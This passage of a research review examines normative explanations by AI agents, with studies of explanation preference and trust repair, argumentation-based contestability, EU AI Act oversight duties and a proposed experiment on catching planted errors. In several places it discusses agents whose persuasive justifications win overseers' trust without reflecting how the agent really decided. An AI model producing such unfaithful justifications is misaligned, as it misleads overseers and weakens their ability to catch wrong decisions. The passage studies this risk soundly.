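None of these involves a norm. In the Deontic Argumentation Calculus, an attack is a claim that some norm is inapplicable, and one can dispute its premises, whereas an "attack" in a neural network is a negative weight that lowers another node's activity. One could restate the Shapley values for the deletion in the same vocabulary, with unlawful processing supporting the deletion at 0.75 and the contract attacking it at 0.15. The result would look like a dispute between the statute and the contract, but it would not include what either requires.

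These methods have an advantage when the argument graph itself produces the decision, as in the systems of Gould and Toni and of Yin and colleagues. The explanation is then faithful for the same reason as the care robot's. But it is a causal explanation, so it doesn't show whether the doctor ought to prescribe the antiviral drug.

### Which explanations people prefer

How people explain a machine's behaviour is a separate question from which explanations are correct. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues studied the first question in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2025; preprint 2024), using 14 short animations of traffic. In one, a blue car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians.

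In the first part, 54 people each watched seven of the animations and explained the blue car's actions in their own words. Half were told that the car was self-driving. For each animation, participants described what the car did and then responded to three prompts: why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal (purpose-based), how the situation influenced the car (mechanistic), and what changes to the scene would make the car act differently (counterfactual). "Mechanistic" here refers to outside causes, such as a pedestrian, and not to the car's software.

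In the second part, 382 other people rated the 986 explanations from those three prompts on five-point scales. Gyevnar and colleagues measured quality by averaging the ratings for whether an explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. Purpose-based explanations had an estimated advantage of 0.09 over counterfactual ones, and mechanistic explanations had one of 0.10. Both advantages are statistically reliable but small, and the purpose-based and mechanistic explanations barely differed. The raters also judged whether each explanation helped them decide when to trust the car. On this question, both kinds had an advantage of only about 0.04 over counterfactual explanations, and for purpose-based explanations it could easily be zero.

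Raters judged how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions, and these ratings predicted both quality and trust better than anything else measured, whichever prompt the explanation came from. It made no difference whether the writer had been told that the car drove itself. Even when people were not asked for purposes, 38% of their plain descriptions contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to".

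Counterfactuals may have received low ratings partly because the prompt asked people to imagine a different scene rather than explain this one directly. Gyevnar and colleagues mention earlier experiments with the opposite result, including one in which people preferred counterfactual explanations from a program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. They suggest that people treat a simple calculation differently from a car that seems to pursue goals.

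The study is only indirect evidence about normative explanations. A purpose need not involve a norm, since a car may overtake simply to arrive sooner. One of the best-rated explanations, at 4.8 out of 5, said that the car wanted to obey traffic laws and keep the pedestrians safe, which combines a purpose with a norm. References to traffic law went with higher ratings, but the raters judged them together with references to the road layout, so it is unclear how much the law contributed.

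The ratings can't show whether the explanations were accurate. The writers saw only an animation and knew nothing about any software that might have driven the car, and the raters knew no more than they did. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction can diverge from more objective measures, such as whether an explanation helps people predict what the car will do next. They also warn that after an accident, a company could attribute human-like intentions to a car to draw attention away from its designers. A customer might likewise be satisfied to hear that the agent deleted the record to comply with data-protection law, even if it had based the decision on the postcode.

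## How do people respond when a machine justifies itself?

When two norms conflict, an agent that follows one has to break the other, so someone may object to either choice. Phillips and Malle (2025), in *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, studied whether a robot can limit the loss of trust by justifying itself. In their terms, an explanation gives the robot's reason for acting, while a justification also gives the norms and values that the action upheld. Suppose the record-keeping agent has deleted a record despite the six-year clause. "I deleted it because the consent field was empty" would be only an explanation. "I deleted it because the company may not hold people's data without a legal ground, and the law outranks the contract" would be a justification.

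Across three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, and did both better than mere explanations. They worked even on participants who thought the robot had made the wrong choice.

### Blaming the agent and trusting it anyway

Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame a robot for a specific violation and, at the same time, appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. Trust concerns what the robot will probably do next, so people can trust it while blaming it for what it has just done. A customer could think that the contract should have prevailed, blame the agent for the deletion, and still expect an agent that considers such conflicts to handle most records well.

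People seem to blame machines much as they blame each other. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which people blamed agents who violated a norm more than agents who followed it, and this difference was the same for humans and machines. The third study also found that the more people blamed one agent in an interaction, the less they blamed the other. If the same holds between an agent and the company that runs it, a customer who is angry with the record-keeping agent may blame the company less for the unlawful processing.

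### What people want an explanation to contain

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked which parts of an explanation people value. In their scenario, a phone assistant called SAM buys you a bus ticket home without asking, although you usually walk or cycle. You press a "please explain" button. Participants ranked five explanations built from SAM's beliefs, its desires, its "valuings" (preferences for one option over another) and links, which say that one step was necessary for a later one:

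| Preference | What the explanation contained | Roughly what SAM would say |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Beliefs and a valuing | There was no bicycle, you had money, and the bus is fastest, which I believe matters most to you |
| Middle | All four elements | The same, plus: you needed a ticket to take the bus, and I wanted you to be able to take it |
| Middle | A valuing only | The bus is fastest, which I believe matters most to you |
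| Lowest | Beliefs only | There was no bicycle, and you had money |
| Lowest | Beliefs and a desire | There was no bicycle, you had money, and I wanted you to be able to take the bus |

The odds that people would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high when it included a valuing, 2.3 times as high when it included beliefs, and 1.7 times as high when it included desires. Including a link cut the odds by more than two-thirds, but this is the least certain result, because only the longest explanation had a link.

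A valuing isn't a norm, but here it similarly explains why the agent chose one available option over the others. LeSAC left this out when it explained why the car hit the tree and not the street lamp. The user can also dispute a valuing. For example, someone who walks home most days may reply that speed is not what matters most to them. The study used one low-stakes scenario and recruited mainly among students and on social media, so it provides only suggestive evidence about explanations that rank a statute above a contract.

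Explaining more does not always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports an experiment with a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 participants, after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers. One group received a full explanation of each action, another a shorter contrastive one, and a third none. On a five-point scale, median trust with contrastive explanations was 3.5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full explanations, it was between 3.0 and 3.2 for both. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation.

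In two of the six scenarios, people who had received a full explanation were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who had received none. These were also the two scenarios in which participants who were shown both kinds of explanation preferred the full one. So asking people which explanation they prefer is a poor way to predict how it will affect their confidence. A possible reason suggested in the paper for the lower confidence is that explanations that are too long or complex put people off.

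In a 2026 study, participants put questions to Delphi, a language model trained to answer moral queries, which appeared as either a humanlike robot or a web page. They rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy, but they criticized it for not justifying its answers and hesitated to rely on such systems in future. The study didn't include a version of Delphi that gave justifications, so its results don't establish whether justifications would have removed the hesitation.

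People may also doubt a machine's standing to give moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers for ethical decisions in the military, participants often refused to credit the artificial adviser even when they agreed with it. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Participants who followed its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

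### Explaining, apologising, denying and compensating

Research on trust repair compares justifications with other responses a machine can give after upsetting somebody, and it usually separates trust in a robot's performance from trust in its morality. Nagy (2023), in *Trust in human-robot collaboration*, explains why moral violations tend to damage trust more. People accept that a competent partner sometimes makes mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. But they expect honest people to stay honest whatever the incentives, so they treat one dishonest act as proof of bad character.

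In Nagy's study, participants played an online search game with a robot teammate that repeatedly broke their trust, either by performing badly or by acting immorally. After each violation, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself, offered compensation or said nothing. According to the later article, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than poor performance did. Compensation was the most effective response, as it increased trust and willingness to collaborate and made people less uncomfortable.

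*Would You Trust Me Now?* (Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, 2025) compared apology, denial and compensation in a laboratory. Denial caused more discomfort than the other two after both types of violation. Apologies worked better on people who were already inclined to trust.

Findings on apologies and denials are mixed. In seven experiments with robots, apologies repaired trust in three, made no difference in three and reduced it in one. *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, 2019) cites a study in which participants trusted an accountant accused of deliberately misfiling taxes more after a denial than after an apology. Some experiments with robots have likewise found that denial works better after moral violations and apology after failures of competence, but others have found the reverse.

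The experiment closest to the deletion case is by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, because it compares an agent that made a mistake with one that gave priority to one goal over another. In a computer game, 44 students each carried out two military scouting missions. Their orders were to search the area thoroughly and quickly, and a partner with a sensor led them around hidden explosives. For half of them the partner was a human soldier, for the others a four-legged robot. Partway through each mission an explosive went off just ahead, harmlessly. The partner then gave one of two explanations:

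- **Error:** it had advised the participant badly, because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive.
- **Choice:** it had advised the quickest route because "we had to keep moving".

In both cases the partner acknowledged that it had exposed the participant to danger. Participants rated its ability, its benevolence (whether it would act in their interest) and its integrity on five-point scales:

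| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence all rose after the error explanation. After the choice explanation, only ability recovered. Integrity stayed about the same, and benevolence, which had already fallen after the explosion, fell further. The results were similar for human and robot partners. Every mission included an explanation, so part of the recovery may be due to the passing of time, but that can't account for the difference between the two explanations.

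### Why the results conflict

The partner that chose speed gave something close to a justification, and participants thought worse of its motives as a result. Phillips and Malle, however, found that justifications restore trust. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different results.

One difference is who bears the consequences. Phillips and Malle describe their participants as observers who disagreed with the robot, whereas the partner had put the scouts themselves at risk, if only in a game. In the deletion case, the overseer is more like the observer and the customer more like the scout, so the same justification might reassure the overseer and offend the customer.

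The value a machine cites probably matters too. "We were losing time" is a weak reason for leading somebody towards explosives, even on a mission where speed counts. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* offers similar evidence. Participants gave the fewest justifications for a robot that hid something about itself, and were the most likely to extend responsibility to someone other than the robot. The paper suggests that only a powerful overriding norm could outweigh such strong disapproval.

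The studies also differ in what they count as trust. The scouts' ratings of ability recovered after the choice explanation, which fits Phillips and Malle's idea that people come to appreciate the robot's general competence as a decision-maker. A single overall score could have hidden the fall in ratings of benevolence. A justification may therefore persuade people that an agent decides sensibly without persuading them that it is on their side.

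*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* seems to contradict Phillips and Malle more directly. A robot behaved in morally ambiguous ways and gave one of five general aims as its reason: to benefit itself, to benefit others, or to do what is good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the choice of aim had no significant effect. When the robot was in the room, the effects were small and trust did not change significantly. People did hold the robot less responsible for behaviour involving liberty and oppression if it appealed to what is normal. But "normal" here means customary, and appealing to custom is much vaguer than naming the rule that conflicted with the one the robot broke. An ambiguous action may also damage trust less than a clear violation does, which leaves less for an explanation to repair.

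A justification also has to be believable when it comes from a machine. In a study by Vonasch and co-authors, a robot or a human offered people a cookie and $2, and justified the offer by saying it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from the robot but not from the human. As a result, they suspected hidden drawbacks, trusted the robot less and accepted its offer less often.

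People's judgements of a robot can depend on how the experimenter words the story and the question. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that when stories described a robot in terms of mental states, people held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. Without those descriptions, and with a clearer question about responsibility, people instead attributed more intention and praise when the consequences were good. A justification usually attributes beliefs and aims to the machine, so both this language and the norm it cites could affect blame.

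### Trust gained and trust deserved

A justification that restores trust among people who disagree with a decision is very useful to a company that wants customers to accept its agents, but it is a risk for oversight. A well-worded justification may restore an overseer's confidence whether or not the agent deserves it, and none of these results shows that trust rose only where the agent had earned it.

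The scouting game gives some reason for concern. The experimenters assigned the explanations, and a person in another room steered the partner. The same explosion preceded every explanation, so the later difference in trust came from the words, not from anything the partner did. The partner that blamed a weak sensor regained much of its rating for ability, although it gave no sign that the sensor had been fixed and could presumably miss the next explosive too. Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to hinder that recovery. They suggest that it worked as an apology, or that participants blamed the sensor rather than the robot it belonged to.

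They also argue that the aim should be trust that matches the partner's real qualities, and that losing trust can be sensible. By that standard the choice explanation did rather well, assuming it was true. Participants learned that their partner would put speed before their safety, and they came to think it less benevolent. This result would count as a failure if restored trust were the only measure of success.

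The search-game experiment is more troubling, because compensation made people more willing to work with a robot that kept wronging them. People trusted the pancake robot and the drone more when given contrastive explanations than when given full ones. The paper describes both systems as trustworthy, so the added trust is a good result for them, but without a faulty system for comparison, the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would also have raised trust in a system that made bad decisions.

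The way people responded in these experiments is defensible. One disputed decision is weak evidence about how an agent will handle the next thousand, particularly when the dispute is over which of two legitimate norms should prevail. A good justification can be evidence of competence, because it shows that the agent noticed the conflict and had a respectable reason for resolving it as it did. Similarly, people often still trust a judge whose ruling they think is mistaken, once they have read the reasons.

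This defence depends on a link between the justification and how the agent decides. The care robot has such a link, so its overseer can learn something about its future decisions from a sensible justification. A language model may produce the same words without that link, and a listener who has only the words can't tell whether the link exists. People may reject a robot's story about eating cookies with friends, but "the company had no legal ground for holding the data" is plausible from a record-keeping agent whether or not it is true.

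Testing for deserved trust would require at least two agents, one that usually decides well and one that often doesn't, each with and without justifications. Suppose justifications raised average trust in the good agent from 3 to 4 and in the bad one from 2.5 to 3.5. In an experiment with only the good agent, this would look like a success, though people would be no better at telling the two agents apart and might now rely on the bad one. The experiment with both agents should also record what people do, since trust ratings are an imperfect guide to reliance. The participants who called Delphi trustworthy still hesitated to rely on it, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that people's decisions to delegate tasks to a robot depend on more than their overall trust in it.

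## Do normative explanations help overseers catch wrong decisions?

For an overseer, rejecting an agent's wrong decisions matters more than trusting the agent. The available evidence is a philosophical argument that people need an AI system's reasons to use its recommendations responsibly, and a few small studies of people who supervise AI systems or take their advice. None of these studies planted wrong decisions and counted how many of them people caught with and without a normative explanation, so there is no direct answer yet.

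### Why a responsible person needs the reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss Herbert, a human resources manager who chooses among job applicants with the help of an AI system. The system recommends against April because she is a Black woman. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When an AI-supported decision seriously wrongs somebody, there should be a person whom others can fittingly blame. Otherwise nobody has much incentive to take care, and April has nobody from whom to demand an apology.
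2. The system's developers and buyers often can't fill this role. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to single one out. They may also have had no way to foresee this recommendation, or may have built the least biased system possible.
3. A person should therefore make the final decision, and the system should only recommend.
4. People are responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the descriptions that matter.
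5. Without an explanation of the recommendation, they are often not in that position.
6. They therefore need an explanation, and one that gives the system's reasons is especially suitable.

Step 4 is why Herbert may be blameless. If he follows an accredited system that he has good reason to trust, he knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation shows that the system relied on her university, hobbies and postcode, he may notice that the university is historically Black and start to doubt the recommendation.

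Overseers most need an explanation when they disagree with the system. Herbert had April among his top three candidates, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either following or overruling the system would be arbitrary.

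Reasons would help Herbert find the source of his disagreement with the system. They may differ about a fact, such as how much work experience April has, or agree on the facts but differ about what those facts count for. In one version of the case, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as a mark against April's integrity. Herbert agrees that it cancels the degree's value, but he thinks a rich, well-connected family is a reason to hire her. The counterfactual "without the bribe, the system would have recommended her" would not show him which of these roles the bribe played.

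The unlawful processing also has two effects in the deletion case. It triggers the duty to erase the record, and it means the contract's duty to keep the record doesn't apply. An overseer might accept the first effect and dispute the second, but the counterfactual "if the processing had been lawful, the agent would have kept the record" doesn't distinguish between them.

### The weakest step

Step 5 is the most open to doubt, because Herbert could look at past results. If the system's choices had turned out better than his own, he would have a reason to follow it without knowing why it left April out. Baum and colleagues accept this for some cases, but reply that the two track records may be equally good and that it is hard to tell whether a past hire was the best candidate. Their reply is fair for hiring but less convincing for a record-keeping agent, since a lawyer can count the mistakes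 in a sample of old deletions.

A good track record can justify relying on a system, but it doesn't reveal which decisions are wrong, as reasons can. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, Herbert follows it for that reason, and April's case is among the other 5%. His choice is no longer arbitrary, but he still can't know that he is discriminating against her.

The emphasis on disagreement also leaves out mistakes that the overseer and the agent both make. Baum and colleagues argue that a system is of little use if its advice helps only when Herbert would have made the same choice anyway. But if Herbert shares the system's bias, the two will agree, and he will miss the mistake if he reads explanations only when he disagrees.

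More importantly, the argument is about responsibility, not accuracy. Baum and colleagues hold that once Herbert knows how the system treated the bribe, he is responsible for whatever he decides. He could still use that knowledge to overrule a sound recommendation because he likes rich families. An explanation can therefore make an overseer responsible without reducing the number of wrong decisions, so whether it reduces them has to be measured.

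### Doctors and arguments about a diagnosis

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians from two German hospitals to judge explanations written as short arguments. The arguments concern which condition a patient has and contain no obligations or permissions.

The physicians worked through ten real cases of patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Four had epileptic seizures, three had fainted and three had psychogenic seizures, which resemble epilepsy but have a psychological cause. For each case, the physicians gave their own diagnosis and explained it. They then saw three explanations, each built from a statistical model's output:

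- **Attribution:** because the patient has two particular features, this diagnosis is the most likely.
- **Counterfactual:** if two features had been different, another diagnosis would be the most likely.
- **Exclusion:** because of two features, another diagnosis is unlikely.

The last two types covered both of the alternative diagnoses. Every physician rated all three types on a scale from 1 to 5, and there was no group without explanations. The physicians rated attribution the most comprehensible and plausible. They found none of the types very complete, and most would not use them to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said that nobody had told them how reliable the system was, and that it was odd to get the same kinds of argument for easy and difficult cases. They rated the exclusion arguments poorly, although they often ruled out other diagnoses in their own explanations.

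The study can't show whether the arguments help doctors catch mistakes. The physicians had already committed to a diagnosis, with an average certainty of 4.13 out of 5, and in eight of the ten cases they all diagnosed correctly. Liedeker and colleagues did not measure whether an explanation changed anyone's mind.

One design choice would make some mistakes harder to find. The program took the two features that most influenced the model's prediction. If medical experts had not listed one of them as relevant to the diagnosis, the program replaced it with a less influential feature that they had listed. This makes the argument more sensible to a doctor, but if the model relied on something irrelevant, the doctor would not see it.

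### Supervising moral decisions

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the overseer's task. In it, 72 people supervised two agents in simulated fires, with decisions such as whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim. The agents estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6. One agent passed decisions scoring above 3.5 to the human, and the other passed only those above 5.0. People could always take a decision from the agent or hand one back.

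Everyone learned the options, the estimated sensitivity and who was to decide. One group got no further information, a second also saw how much each feature of the situation contributed to the estimate, and a third also saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. The third group's explanation is the closest to a normative one because it lists considerations for and against each action, but it cites no norms or priorities.

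People who saw the consequences accepted the agents' allocations less often than the other two groups did. They mostly overrode the agents by making decisions themselves. The type of explanation had no significant effect on trust, although Verhagen and colleagues had expected people who saw feature contributions, or no added information, to trust the more autonomous agent's competence more.

With these extra interventions, people who saw the consequences seem to have caught more wrong allocations but also raised more false alarms. In an earlier survey of 54 people, respondents became uncomfortable with an agent deciding once the sensitivity passed about 4.2. By that standard, the more autonomous agent wrongly kept decisions between 4.2 and 5.0. In roughly this range, people who saw the consequences took over more often as the sensitivity rose, while the rates in the other two groups stayed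 flat. But they also took over more often in most of the lower ranges, where the same standard gave no reason to. This pattern comes from a graph with an average of about 25 observations per point, so it is only suggestive.

Verhagen and colleagues also calculated an overall score for meaningful human control, which means that people can influence the agent and understand that they are responsible for what it does. The type of explanation had no significant effect on this score. However, the score equals the lowest of five components, so improving one component does not raise it if another is lower. The most common weak point was people's understanding of the agent. Only 53% of participants noticed any difference between the two agents, although one left 71% of the decisions to them and the other left 19%.

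A participant can also take over a decision without finding any fault in what the agent would have done, for example because they believe "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions".

### When people follow the advice anyway

Overseers may not read an explanation at all. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) observed seven health professionals assigning patients to intensive care, a ward or their homes during a simulated pandemic with too few beds. One agent gave them advice, another split the patients with them, and a third decided alone. All three offered explanations, so the study compares ways of working together, not working with and without explanations.

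The professionals made little use of the explanations because patients kept arriving. One who was watching the autonomous agent said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients. The professionals still considered the explanations useful afterwards, which is another reason not to measure an explanation's effect by asking people whether they like it.

The advising agent's advice came from the choices of ten people who were not medical experts. Many of the professionals assumed it represented what doctors in general would do, so they took the agent's disagreement as a sign to change their decision. One disregarded the explanations because of the same assumption. The study doesn't report how many of the changed decisions were wrong, but the professionals' reason for changing them was mistaken. An explanation that gave the source of the advice might have helped more than one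 that listed the patient's features.

In a later, larger triage experiment by the same research group, participants complied better with ethical guidelines when an agent advised them or handled only the patients they assigned to it than when it handled all the patients alone (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025). This suggests that how much of the work people do themselves affects their compliance, but the experiment did not compare explanations.

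Yin and colleagues cite studies in which people given a recommendation and an explanation by a system either relied on the advice too much or dismissed it without enough thought. Normative explanations may be especially likely to cause over-reliance, because they give the overseer a respectable reason to approve. If the agent deletes a record because a consent field is blank, the overseer can look up the erasure rule, confirm that the agent has described it correctly, and feel that the check is complete, even though the field may be blank by mistake.

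### Disputing a fact, a norm or a priority

An overseer who finds a mistake also needs a way to correct it. Leofante and colleagues call a system contestable if it can explain itself, receive an objection and the grounds for it, and redress the problem when the objection succeeds. The objection may concern one output, the reasoning behind it, or the whole system. For the loan applicant who took parental leave, redress could mean adding an exception to the rule about career breaks.

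Formal argumentation suits this well because a program can recompute the verdict after each change. Suppose the overseer finds a signed consent form that covers the processing of the customer's record. In the argumentation framework for the deletion, the fact of unlawful processing gives way to its opposite, with these effects:

1. The argument for erasing the record loses its premise, because nothing triggers the erasure rule.
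2. The argument that the breach can't be undone also fails, because there was no breach.
3. All the objections to keeping the record relied on the unlawful processing, so they fail too.
4. The contract requires the company to keep lawfully processed data, and these data now count as such. Nothing attacks this argument, so the company must keep the record.

The result is less satisfactory if the overseer only casts doubt on the fact. Suppose the form is illegible, so the program removes "the processing was unlawful" without adding that it was lawful. Nothing then opposes an earlier argument for keeping the record, which is that the company ought to process data lawfully and ought to keep lawfully processed data. The program again concludes that the company must keep the record. But a duty to process data lawfully is no evidence that the company did so. It may be wise to keep the record for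 now, since deletion is hard to reverse, but the program should report that it doesn't know whether the processing was lawful.

The overseer could instead dispute the norms, for example by adding a missing rule about court orders. In the version with the six-year clause, reversing the priority between the statute and the contract would also change the verdict from erasing to keeping. Not everyone should be able to make all these changes. A customer could reasonably be allowed to submit a consent form, but not to rank their contract above the law.

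*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model writes arguments and a solver determines which ones to accept. In the paper's medical example, the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition that the drug treats. If a doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication, the solver may recommend against the drug. Each argument would point to the text it came from. Someone overseeing the deletion could therefore see that "there was no consent" came from an empty database field, and would know to look for the paper form.

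Yin and colleagues propose a system that would rank several options instead of recommending one, and show the evidence for and against each. People could challenge the evidence, its weight or the ranking. For the customer's record, the overseer would see the case for keeping it beside the case for erasing it. This might reduce over-reliance, though people can still follow the top-ranked option without thinking. Yin and colleagues also want small changes in the evidence to cause only small changes in the ranking, but say it is unclear whether existing methods guarantee this.

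These are still proposals. Leofante and colleagues claim that argumentation can deliver contestable AI, but leave the evidence to future work. Vasileiou and colleagues list open questions about such systems, including whether people can easily find and correct mistakes, whether joint decisions contain fewer errors, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work alone. Overseers can also introduce errors. An overseer who accepts a forged consent form as genuine will turn a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and the program will produce a valid explanation for it.

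Recomputing the verdict doesn't bring back a record the agent has deleted. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews work on accountability as a process in which somebody gives an account, and others question it and then reach a judgment. Remedies may then include correcting the error, compensating the person harmed and preventing a repetition. Here, the company might restore the record from a backup and fix whatever left the consent field blank.

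### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act gives some support to overseers and to people affected by decisions, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely on a system too much), interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

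Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation to explain a decision that affects them and that it based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies to most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring, so April could rely on it. It doesn't expressly require the explanation to name a norm or a priority, though the rule that settled a decision is arguably one of that decision's main elements.

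An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties in Article 14 now apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is in a different chapter from those duties and was originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, whose main requirements now start later.

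The record-keeping agent is probably not on the high-risk list, so neither article would help its overseer or the customer. Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which Leofante and colleagues cite for its right to contest a decision, might help the customer. That right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, so whether it applies would depend on what the customer lost through the deletion.

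### An experiment that would answer the question

A suitable experiment would ask people with some training in data protection to review an agent's decisions to keep or delete records. Each person would see 60 decisions, 12 of them wrong, along with the contracts, consent forms and court orders. Lawyers would check every case beforehand, and the experiment would use only those on which they agreed. The wrong decisions would contain three kinds of planted error:

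| Error | Example | What the overseer has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The consent field is blank, but there is a signed form | The form contradicts the agent's premise |
| Missing norm | The agent has no rule about court orders | An applicable rule is absent from the explanation |
| Wrong priority | The agent ranks a contract above the statute | The agent has the ranking the wrong way round |

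The experimenters would assign people at random to one of six groups:

- **No explanation:** only the decision and the documents.
- **Feature attribution:** the contribution of each fact to the decision.
- **Short normative explanation:** the winning norm and the fact that triggered it.
- **Full normative explanation:** the same, with the strongest objection, the reply to it and any priority used.
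- **Contestable explanation:** the full version, with the option to change a fact, norm or priority and see the new verdict.
- **Persuasive text:** the best case that a language model can make for the decision, whether or not it reflects how the agent decided.

In every group except the last, the explanation of a wrong decision must come from the same faulty fact, norm or priority that produced the decision. If the experimenters wrote explanations that left out the fault, they would be testing unfaithful explanations in every group that received them. The persuasive text is there to measure over-reliance, since it gives people a reason to approve without giving them reliable information about the agent.

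The two main outcomes are the detection rate, which is the share of wrong decisions that people reject, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right decisions that they reject. Overall accuracy would be misleading. Suppose that out of 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong, and that explanations have the following effect (the figures are invented):

| | Wrong decisions rejected | Right decisions rejected | Judgments that are correct |
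|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 30 of 50 (60%) | 190 of 950 (20%) | 79% |
| With explanations | 20 of 50 (40%) | 95 of 950 (10%) | 87.5% |

With explanations, people approve more decisions, both right and wrong. They catch fewer mistakes, but their accuracy rises because most decisions are right. Psychologists measure how well people distinguish two kinds of case separately from how readily they say yes or no. A standard measure of the first is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The value of d′ is about 1.09 without explanations and 1.03 with them, so the explanations do not make people better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

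The experiment would need more people than the existing studies had. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 60% to 75%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 150 independent judgments of wrong decisions per group. Forty people per group, each making 12 such judgments, would provide 480, but judgments by the same person tend to be similar. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the 480 are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. Six groups would therefore require about 240 people, and more to compare the three kinds of error separately.

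Reviewers should also mark the fact, norm or priority that they think is wrong. A reviewer who rejects a deletion because the contract seems important, but overlooks the consent form, is right by luck and couldn't tell the company what to repair. Half the people in each group should work under time pressure, since the triage study suggests that reviewers may not read a long explanation. The experimenters should record how long each review takes, because a full explanation that helps reviewers catch a few more mistakes but doubles the reviewing time might do less good than a second reviewer.

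One in five decisions is wrong in this design, which is probably far more than in a working system. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one. A follow-up study should therefore run for weeks with far fewer errors, to test whether they still check the consent form after the agent's explanation has been right a hundred times in a row.
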